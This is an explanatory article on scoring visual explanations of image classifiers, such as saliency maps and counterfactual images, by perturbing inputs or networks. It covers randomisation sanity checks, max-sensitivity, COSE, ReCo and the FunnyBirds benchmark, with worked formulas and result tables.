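# Scoring Visual Explanations of Neural Networks by Perturbation

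## Saliency maps, counterfactual images and why inspection alone misleads

A visual explanation is a picture meant to show why a neural network gave its answer about an image. The two main kinds are saliency maps and counterfactual images. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each pixel or region mattered to the network's output, usually drawn as a heatmap. A counterfactual image is a copy of the input, edited as little as possible so that the network assigns it to a different chosen class. Developers use both to look for faults in a network, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

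People often judge saliency maps and counterfactual images by whether they look right. Scoring by perturbation instead means changing the input in a chosen way, then measuring how much the explanation changes or checking whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the type used in most older work on saliency, many of these layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Between layers, the network usually applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can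 be any real number.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If S(c) is the logit for class c, its probability is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

where the sum runs over all the classes k. Take a network with three classes, finch, sparrow and wren, and logits of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities come out at 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Now lower the sparrow logit from 3 to 1 and leave the rest alone. The finch probability rises to 96.5%, although the network's score for "finch" has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits for this reason, since a procedure that tries to raise a probability can do it by pushing the other classes down.

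### Making the pictures

An attribution method is a procedure that produces a saliency map. The simplest produces the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. At each pixel, the map shows the largest gradient magnitude among the three colour channels.

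Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works further up the network, at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map to get one weight per map, takes the weighted sum of the maps, and keeps only the positive part. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells on VGG-16, a standard network of the time), so software enlarges it to the size of the image.

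Integrated Gradients averages the network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline, usually an all-black image, to the real photograph. Each pixel's value is its average gradient multiplied by its difference from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. The paper's example is the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so a plain gradient assigns the input no importance. The average gradient between x = 0 and x = 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in output. In general, the values in an Integrated Gradients map add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and on the baseline.

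A counterfactual image is more complicated to produce. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes a second photograph that the network assigns to the target class and searches it for a region that pushes the network towards that class when swapped into the original. Many recent methods instead use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in small steps. In *DocVCE* (2025), which makes counterfactuals for document images, two gradients steer each step, one from the classifier towards the target class and one from a distance measure back towards the original. ACE, as *FiRe* (2026) describes it, instead starts with an adversarial change, a small one computed to alter the prediction, and uses the diffusion model to turn it into something a person can understand.

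### Faithfulness and plausibility

If every training photograph of one finch species shows it on a lichen-covered branch, and no other bird in the collection perches on lichen, a network can score very well by responding to the lichen and ignoring the bird. For a network that does this, one saliency map of a new photograph might highlight the branch, while another traces the beak, eye and wing bars. The branch map is correct, although anyone who knows birds would think it was broken. The other map looks more convincing, but it would lead viewers to believe that the network has learned what a finch looks like. They would discover the mistake when the network failed to recognize a finch somewhere else, such as on a telephone wire.

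The branch map is faithful, meaning it reflects what the network used, while the beak map is plausible, meaning it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) treats these as separate properties and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The paper is about language-processing systems, but its definitions also apply to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, sets a stricter standard, under which a saliency map should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

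Nobody can check by eye whether a saliency map is right, because nobody knows beforehand what the network used. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, it marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may have relied on the leaf, or the method may have gone wrong, and the picture would look the same either way. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method or from the side effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead. Anyone who uses perturbation scores has to answer that objection, and the side effects in particular have proved hard to remove.

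### The 2018 sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the classic evidence that inspecting a saliency map is not enough to judge it. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and checked whether the map changed. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a good deal.

They randomised one more layer or block at each stage, from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the map for the same image each time. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact. The networks were Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and several small ones trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They compared the maps before and after randomisation using Spearman's rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM)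 and a comparison of edge directions. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares two images patch by patch.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed the paper's test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop computes the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both produce crisp, attractive pictures. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear when similarity was measured by SSIM on Inception v3, where its maps stayed near the top of the similarity range, as did those of the two methods that failed.

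After several blocks were randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a junco. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The simpler product of gradient and input behaved in much the same way.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess at random on new images, yet its Guided Backprop map still put positive values across most of a handwritten digit. They also ran an edge detector, a filter that involves no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, so an analyst who expects to see a bird's outline will find one in either picture.

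The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who responded to a workshop version of the same work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...*. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels exactly zero whatever the weights are, and two maps correlate highly just because they share so many zeros. When they counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply to around 0.4. Both maps are also multiplied by the same image, which explains the remaining correlation, since two random vectors multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.42 on average. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of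 the weights.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blamed the choice of task. When an image contains only one centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, so similar maps can't be used to judge the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer lay in only part of the picture. In one, they placed an image from one group of classes (such as an espresso) beside an image from another (such as a baboon) and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the sanity check, as did the plain gradient.

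The most damaging critique is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022). SSIM includes a term for how two patches vary together, which is close to zero for unrelated noise. A method that returned new random noise for every network would therefore get an excellent score, and plain gradients in deep networks do resemble noise. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network with shortcut connections that bypass layers, randomising a single layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should have changed little. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked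 highest and measured the fall in class probability, Guided Backprop beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. They concluded that randomisation can serve as a pass-or-fail check but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Some of the critics had a stake in methods that score poorly on the test. Sundararajan and Taly helped invent Integrated Gradients, and several of Binder's co-authors invented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). But Yona and Greenfeld had no such stake, and the argument about noise rests on algebra. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later repaired the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and the other measures how much more disordered the map becomes after the whole network is randomized. In the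 second version, Guided Backprop rose above the plain gradient. The maps from every method they tried changed to some degree, so every method passed the pass-or-fail check, though none did well in absolute terms and a purely random map did not always come last.

So the 2018 verdict on Guided Backprop no longer holds in general. The warning about inspection still holds, and the critics strengthened it. Sundararajan and Taly objected that maps are usually drawn in a way that discards the signs, which are the information that changed. Researchers still run the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 network and found that the maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that calls for the result of at least one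 randomisation check, together with a faithfulness score and a stability score.

### Three perturbation tests

Perturbation tests change the image in three ways and keep the network fixed, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues did.

One test is to change the input for a known reason and compare the explanations before and after. If we paint out the lichen in the finch photograph, a faithful map should shift, but it should stay the same if we brighten the photograph too slightly to affect the prediction. The test requires the network, the original and altered images, an expectation of how the map should respond, and a working attribution method to compute the second map. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) separates scores of this type from those that need only a finished map. The result is an explanation distance, a number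 for how different the two maps are, such as one minus their SSIM. Whether a large distance is good or bad depends on why the image was changed.

Another is to change what the explanation marks and watch the prediction. In the deletion test, software masks pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the network's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output drops sharply early on, so a low average is good. The insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the pixels. Each test requires the network, an image, a class, a rule for filling masked pixels, and a map, which can come from any source, including a person drawing by hand. It returns one number per image, usually the area under the curve of outputs. A related group of scores, listed in the catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, alters pixels individually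 or in sets and checks whether the change in the prediction matches the values the map gave them. The choice of output matters because the logit and the softmax probability can move differently, as the finch and the sparrow showed. Gevaert and colleagues track the logit, while *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the softmax probability. An image with many masked pixels is also an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's output may fall for that reason alone.

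The remaining way is to treat the change itself as the explanation and score it. The edited image is called a counterfactual, and it answers the question posed in *MaskDiME* (2026), "What must change in this image for the model to decide differently?" An ordinary saliency map addresses why the network chose finch, whereas a counterfactual addresses why it chose finch rather than sparrow. The test needs the network, the original image, the edited image and the target class, but no saliency map. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports both basic results, the flip rate and how close the edited images stay to the originals. The flip rate is the share of edited images that change the prediction to the intended class. Neither result is much use alone, because replacing the finch with a photograph of a sparrow would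 flip the prediction nearly every time, and returning the finch image unchanged would score perfectly on closeness.

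## Measuring how far an explanation moves when the input changes

A tester changes the finch photograph, for example by brightening it or flipping it left to right, and runs the attribution method on both versions. If the change moved parts of the image, the tester reverses it on the second map so that the beak is in the same place in both maps. The score is the explanation distance between the two maps, averaged over many images.

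The reversal is there because a flipped photograph ought to give a flipped map. Write f for the network, x for the image and Φ for the attribution method. A photometric change h alters only brightness, colour or sharpness, so the two maps should be equal as they stand:

Φ(f, x) = Φ(f, h(x)).

A geometric change g, such as a flip or a shift, moves the contents of the picture, so the maps should be equal after the tester reverses g:

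Φ(f, x) = g⁻¹(Φ(f, g(x))).

These two properties are called invariance and equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) built robustness measures on them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, using tools from geometric deep learning, the study of networks designed around symmetries. Both equations assume that the network treats the two pictures alike. A network trained only on upright finches may use different evidence for an upside-down one, in which case its map should change. Rotating the picture also pushes its corners out of the frame, and rotating it back does not restore them.

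### Choosing a distance

The L2 distance between two maps is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel-by-pixel differences. It depends on the maps' units, so multiplying every value in both maps by ten also multiplies the distance by ten, although the heatmaps look the same. Once a small highlight no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't change the L2 distance, so a shift of five pixels gives the same distance as a shift of fifty.

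Pearson correlation solves the problem of units because it stays the same when all the values are multiplied by one positive number or a constant is added to them. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the pixels. A map with one very bright spot and a map that fades gently from the same spot count as identical if they rank the pixels the same way. Each of the thousands of background pixels also counts as much as a pixel on the beak, even if the order of the background pixels is nearly arbitrary.

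SSIM compares the averages (μ), variances (σ²) and covariance (σ₁₂) of two maps:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Software usually applies the formula to small windows and averages the results. A window that is blank in both maps scores a perfect 1, so two maps with small highlights in different places can come out as very similar.

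In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) ran two checks on six candidate distances. They moved a spot across a 32-by-32 image in 100 steps, and separately added more and more noise to an image. All six distances rose as they should, but this is a weak test. SSIM and L2 varied more under noise. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, was unstable for small highlights. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must be moved and how far to turn one map into the other, took a lot of computing. Fel and colleagues chose one minus the absolute value of Spearman's correlation. Because of the absolute value, a map that ranks the pixels in exactly the reverse order oddly gets a distance of zero.

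### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a movement score that researchers still use, called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the map that any small change to the image can produce:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Lower max-sensitivity is better. An earlier criterion, from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), divides the change in the map by the change in the image. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off, so that ratio may have no upper limit. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's values do.

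In practice, researchers estimate the maximum rather than compute it exactly. Gevaert and colleagues followed the original procedure of drawing 50 random samples within a radius of 0.1, but first scaled every map to unit length so that methods with large values would not look worse. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so 50 random draws will almost certainly miss the worst case. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses a score of this kind and describes it as a weaker measure than a deliberate search for the worst case, which takes more computation and is hard to apply to attribution methods whose maps change abruptly.

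The flaw is easy to see. An attribution method that returns the same drawing of a circle for every photograph has a max-sensitivity of exactly zero, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues pointed this out themselves. Something like it happens with real methods too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes sanity checks that randomise the network's weights or shuffle the image's pixels, changes so drastic that a map ought to move a great deal. It reports sensitivity near zero for Grad-CAM on two sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. As a max-sensitivity, that figure would look excellent. (If nobody scaled the maps first, a tiny L2 distance could also mean only that the map's values were tiny.)

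To address this, Yeh and colleagues reported max-sensitivity alongside infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. They then tried SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, it cut the max-sensitivity of the gradient map from 1.16 to 0.59 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.93 to 0.48, while infidelity barely changed (from 0.25 to 0.24 and from 0.24 to 0.23, respectively). On MNIST, smoothing the plain gradient improved both scores considerably. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, smoothing left the gradient map's max-sensitivity at 1.15.

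So a steadier map is not necessarily less faithful. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that smoothing trades fidelity to the network at the image itself for fidelity averaged over the images around it. Maps can also do well on one score and badly on the other. On ImageNet, a method that Yeh and colleagues had built to minimise infidelity produced maps with by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the worst max-sensitivity in the comparison, 1.33.

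### Small changes that redraw the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used a harsher test than random noise. They searched for small changes to the input that would alter the map but not the prediction. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified correctly. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing the network's internal activity on the input with that on a reference image.

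Their algorithm altered the image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, with a cap on how much any pixel could change. Among the resulting images that kept the original prediction, it selected the one whose map had changed most. One version reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third increased the importance of a region the attacker chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the focus of all three methods' maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

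Ghorbani and colleagues also ran a control in which they raised or lowered every pixel at random by the same maximum amount. At a size of 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for every method, yet the overall shape of the maps barely changed. Counting shared pixels treats a shift of one pixel as a complete miss, and the distance between the two maps' centres of mass agreed better with the visible change. By all three measures, the deliberate changes altered the maps more than the random ones did, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust method.

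The mathematics explains why this is possible. If δ is the small change to the image, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives, which records how fast the slope itself varies. In a purely linear network the slope is the same everywhere, H is zero, and no change to the image can alter the map. Now add one curved function q, so that the score is q(w·x) for a list of weights w. The relative change in each pixel's importance is

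(w·δ) × q″(w·x) / q′(w·x).

An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so a large image is easier to attack than a small one. This fits the experiments, in which the maps of the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

Ghorbani and colleagues gave a good reply to this in the same paper. A gradient map records the network's slope at one image. If the slope is different at a neighbouring image, the correct map is different too, so the fragility is in the network, not the attribution method. Yeh and colleagues raised a similar objection to lowering max-sensitivity for its own sake, because a map that stays the same while the network's behaviour changes becomes less faithful.

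The reply explains why the attribution method may not be at fault, but it doesn't help the person who has to use the map. A doctor choosing where to take a biopsy can do little with a highlight that jumps between two indistinguishable slides, whatever the cause. The cause matters a lot for scoring, because max-sensitivity measures how far the map moved but not how much the network changed, so a poor attribution method and a fragile network can get the same bad score.

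### COSE

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, took a step towards separating the two by sorting the comparisons according to whether the prediction changed. If it stayed the same, the map should stay the same, and if it changed, the map should change. Let M be the original map and M′ the map after the change, with any geometric shift reversed. Then

consistency = average of SSIM(M, M′) over the pairs with the same prediction,

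sensitivity = average of 1 − SSIM(M, M′) over the pairs with different predictions,

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

Higher is better for all three scores, so sensitivity here means nearly the opposite of max-sensitivity. The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A method with a consistency of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.30 gets 0.48 / 1.10, or 0.44, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. The harmonic mean also gives low scores to two useless maps that an ordinary average would score at 0.50. A constant map, with a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, gets a COSE of 0. A map of fresh random noise, with a consistency of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.95, gets about 0.10.

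The pairs come from changing either the image or the network. Most movement scores change only the image. Daroya and colleagues used photometric changes (blur, contrast, brightness, equalisation, smoothness, sharpness and colour) and geometric ones (shifts, rotations and flips). They used the same changes during training, so the altered images are not out of distribution. For sensitivity, they also changed the network. They saved copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and compared a checkpoint's map with the finished network's map whenever the two networks disagreed about the image. They preferred this to the randomised weights of Adebayo and colleagues because an ordinary user could end up with any of the checkpoints.

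The experiment covered seven attribution methods, eight types of model and five datasets. The models came from four architectures, two convolutional (ResNet50 and the more recent ConvNeXt) and two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16), each with supervised and self-supervised pre-training, which means pre-training with and without human labels. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), CUB200 (200 bird species), EuroSAT (satellite pictures) and Oxford102 (flowers). Besides Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the methods were:

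- Grad-CAM++, which adds second-order gradients to Grad-CAM
- BlurIG, which follows a path of blurred copies of the image instead of fading it in from black
- Guided IG, which picks its path according to which pixels have the smallest gradients
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the image

The table gives COSE in per cent. The architecture columns are plain averages of the five dataset scores that Daroya and colleagues published, and the last column is the overall figure they reported.

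| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 61.3 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 54.6 |

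Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of model-dataset combinations, and BlurIG in 22.5%. Grad-CAM also had the highest average consistency. In the checkpoint comparison, Grad-CAM and LIME maps became more similar to those from the finished network as accuracy rose.

On ResNet50 it did worst on birds, scoring 44.0% on CUB200 compared with about 62% on each of the other four datasets. Daroya and colleagues suggest that the method highlights areas too large to show the small differences between species. Another possibility is that the score itself is flawed. If blurring a photograph changes the prediction from "finch" to "sparrow", the network may have used the same head and beak both times. COSE would then penalise a faithful map for hardly moving.

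Every method scored higher on transformers than on convolutional networks when averaged over the datasets, although deletion-based scores conflict with this result. Daroya and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because transformers process the whole image at once. Their figures also suggest that the type of network doesn't fully explain the scores. Grad-CAM++ scored 42.9% on ResNet50 and 63.4% on ConvNeXt, both convolutional, and its ConvNeXt score was higher than its score on either transformer.

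According to the paper's text, stronger changes to the image generally lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, mostly for photometric changes. The chart's caption gives the opposite trend for photometric changes. Geometric changes gave about the same scores at any strength.

COSE gives low scores to constant maps and noise, but an unfaithful method can still score high. Suppose an attribution method ignored the pixels and drew concentric rings around the centre of the frame, with a different spacing for each predicted class. Its map would stay the same whenever the prediction did, even after a flip or a rotation, and would change whenever the prediction changed. Only shifts would reduce its consistency. The method would get a high COSE even though its maps contain no information about which part of the picture the network used.

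### Movement against a baseline

Sorting by prediction still leaves the problem of noise. Suppose network A has smooth maps, network B has grainy ones, and both rely on the lichen in an image. When a tester paints out the lichen, A's map moves by 0.30 and B's by 0.65. When the tester instead paints out an equally large patch of empty sky, which affects neither prediction, A's map moves by 0.10 and B's by 0.60. Most of B's movement therefore had nothing to do with the lichen. Subtracting the movement for the sky leaves 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so A's map responds more strongly to the lichen even though B's moved further.

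The irrelevant change has to be of equal size because bigger changes tend to move maps further whatever their content. COSE doesn't match sizes but picks the strength of each change at random. Strong changes probably cause most of the flipped predictions, so part of the measured sensitivity may come from strength alone. The random control of Ghorbani and colleagues does match sizes, since it has the same cap per pixel as the deliberate attack. Even with matched sizes, subtraction only partly corrects the problem, because when the distance can't exceed 1, a map that already moves by 0.60 can move at most 0.40 further.

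Three years before COSE, Fel and colleagues built a baseline into their score, but they changed the network and kept the image the same. They split each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compared the map from the network that had not seen it with the maps from the networks that had. Pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly form the baseline, and pairs in which only one did should show larger distances. Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a single threshold separates the two groups. The score at a threshold γ is the share of distances up to γ that come from baseline pairs, plus the share of distances above γ that come from the other pairs, minus 1. ReCo is the highest score across all thresholds, with 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none.

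Noise does not raise the score here, because a map that moves a lot in every pair gives two overlapping groups. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks, SmoothGrad had a ReCo of only 0.02, against 0.20 for the plain gradient. Its smoothing, which did so well on max-sensitivity, did not help tell right predictions from wrong ones. RISE, which masks the picture thousands of times and records which masks keep the class score high, scored 0.59.

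The network affected the scores even more than the method did. Fel and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 and the plain gradient's from 0.15 to 0.81. Grad-CAM's rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, and Grad-CAM++'s fell from 0.49 to 0.24. A movement score therefore depends on both the attribution method and the network, and a ranking of methods on one network may not hold on another.

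### Allowing for the network's own change

Later measures try to remove the part of the movement that comes from the network. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its output. Quantus, a software library of explanation scores, includes the version that divides by the change in the input. It measures both changes as proportions of the original values and reports the largest ratio. By default it discards any case in which the prediction changes, which avoids penalizing a map for changing when the prediction does but also leaves out everything that COSE calls sensitivity.

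*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a copy of an image as similar only if it is close to the original and the logit of the predicted class stays within a margin δ of its original value. The score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average L2 distance between the original's map and the maps of such copies, and lower scores are better. Simple noise was a poor way to make these copies because the network misclassified about half the images with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues therefore trained a small image generator for each picture, which took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

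Tests of the idea used pairs of networks, one properly trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two reached 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. An older measure, which compares an image's map with the maps of its neighbours in the training set, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the properly trained network and fourth on the other. On chest X-rays, Guided Backprop fell from third to last under the same measure. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks in every pair.

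That is useful evidence that OSR depends less on the network, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. The examples used a margin of 5 logits, which is wide given that the finch's and wren's logits differed by only 4. The older reply also still applies when the logits match, because two images can have the same logit and quite different gradients. SmoothGrad, the second most robust method, had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well a map's values predict the fall in the logit when pixels are removed.

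Other recent work no longer treats a steady map as a goal in itself. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, judge explanations by their alignment with the model, and describe existing evaluation methods as fragmented and hard to calibrate. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) accepts that the fault may lie in the network and retrains it. It uses the equivariance of the network's maps as a training signal, so that the network relies on matching parts of the picture before and after a transformation. A network trained this way should score well on geometric consistency, but that score is no longer an independent test of it.

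Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, applied the measurement to classifiers that explain their decisions by parts of the object, such as a bird's head or wing. They recorded the evidence assigned to each part, removed all the other parts from the picture, and recorded it again. The total change, divided by the total original evidence, should be zero if each part's evidence comes from that part alone. For a typical existing method it was between 8% and 52%, because a transformer mixes information from the whole picture into every patch. They also did the reverse, covering only the part with the picture's average colour. The covered part kept 75% to 95% of its original evidence in existing models, but 3% in their own model, which processes each part separately. That 3% came from the coloured patch.

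## Input changes with a known right answer

A tester who guesses that the network uses lichen will expect the map to change when they paint the lichen out of the finch photograph. If the map does not change, either the map or the guess could be wrong. Several research groups have therefore built images, or whole networks, for which they know beforehand which parts of the picture matter.

### FunnyBirds

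*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces 50 invented species of cartoon bird, rendered from 3D models. Every species has the same plain body and its own combination of beak (4 kinds), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). The background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary at random. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

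Software can render the same scene without the beak, which leaves no grey hole. A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a network that had only seen complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues also randomly removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird could belong to several species, so during training they counted any species that had all the remaining parts as correct.

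To score a saliency map, software adds up the attribution inside each part's outline. It counts a part as important if that sum exceeds a set share of the map's total. The map then gets three scores between 0 and 1.

Completeness combines four checks. The first compares the parts that the map marks with whichever set of parts sufficient to identify the species overlaps them most. The second removes every unmarked part and checks that the prediction stays the same, and the third removes the marked parts and checks that it changes. A map that marked the whole bird would pass all three, so the fourth measures how many unimportant parts and background objects the map leaves unmarked. A part or object is unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5%. The fourth check makes up half of the completeness score, and the average of the first three makes up the rest.

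Correctness measures whether the map ranks the parts properly. Software removes one part at a time, records how far the logit falls, and compares the order of the falls with the order of the map's part scores:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average Spearman correlation).

Suppose removing the beak lowers the logit by 6, removing the wings by 4, the tail by 3, the feet by 1 and the eyes by 0. If the map ranks the wings above the beak but otherwise gets the order right, the correlation is 0.9 and the correctness is 0.95.

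For contrastivity, software picks two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird, with no part in both pairs. It computes a map for each species and checks that each map puts more attribution on its own species' pair than the other map does. Random maps would score about 0.5 on both correctness and contrastivity, so a score of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. The table gives half of them.

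| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Chefer LRP | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
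| RISE | VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

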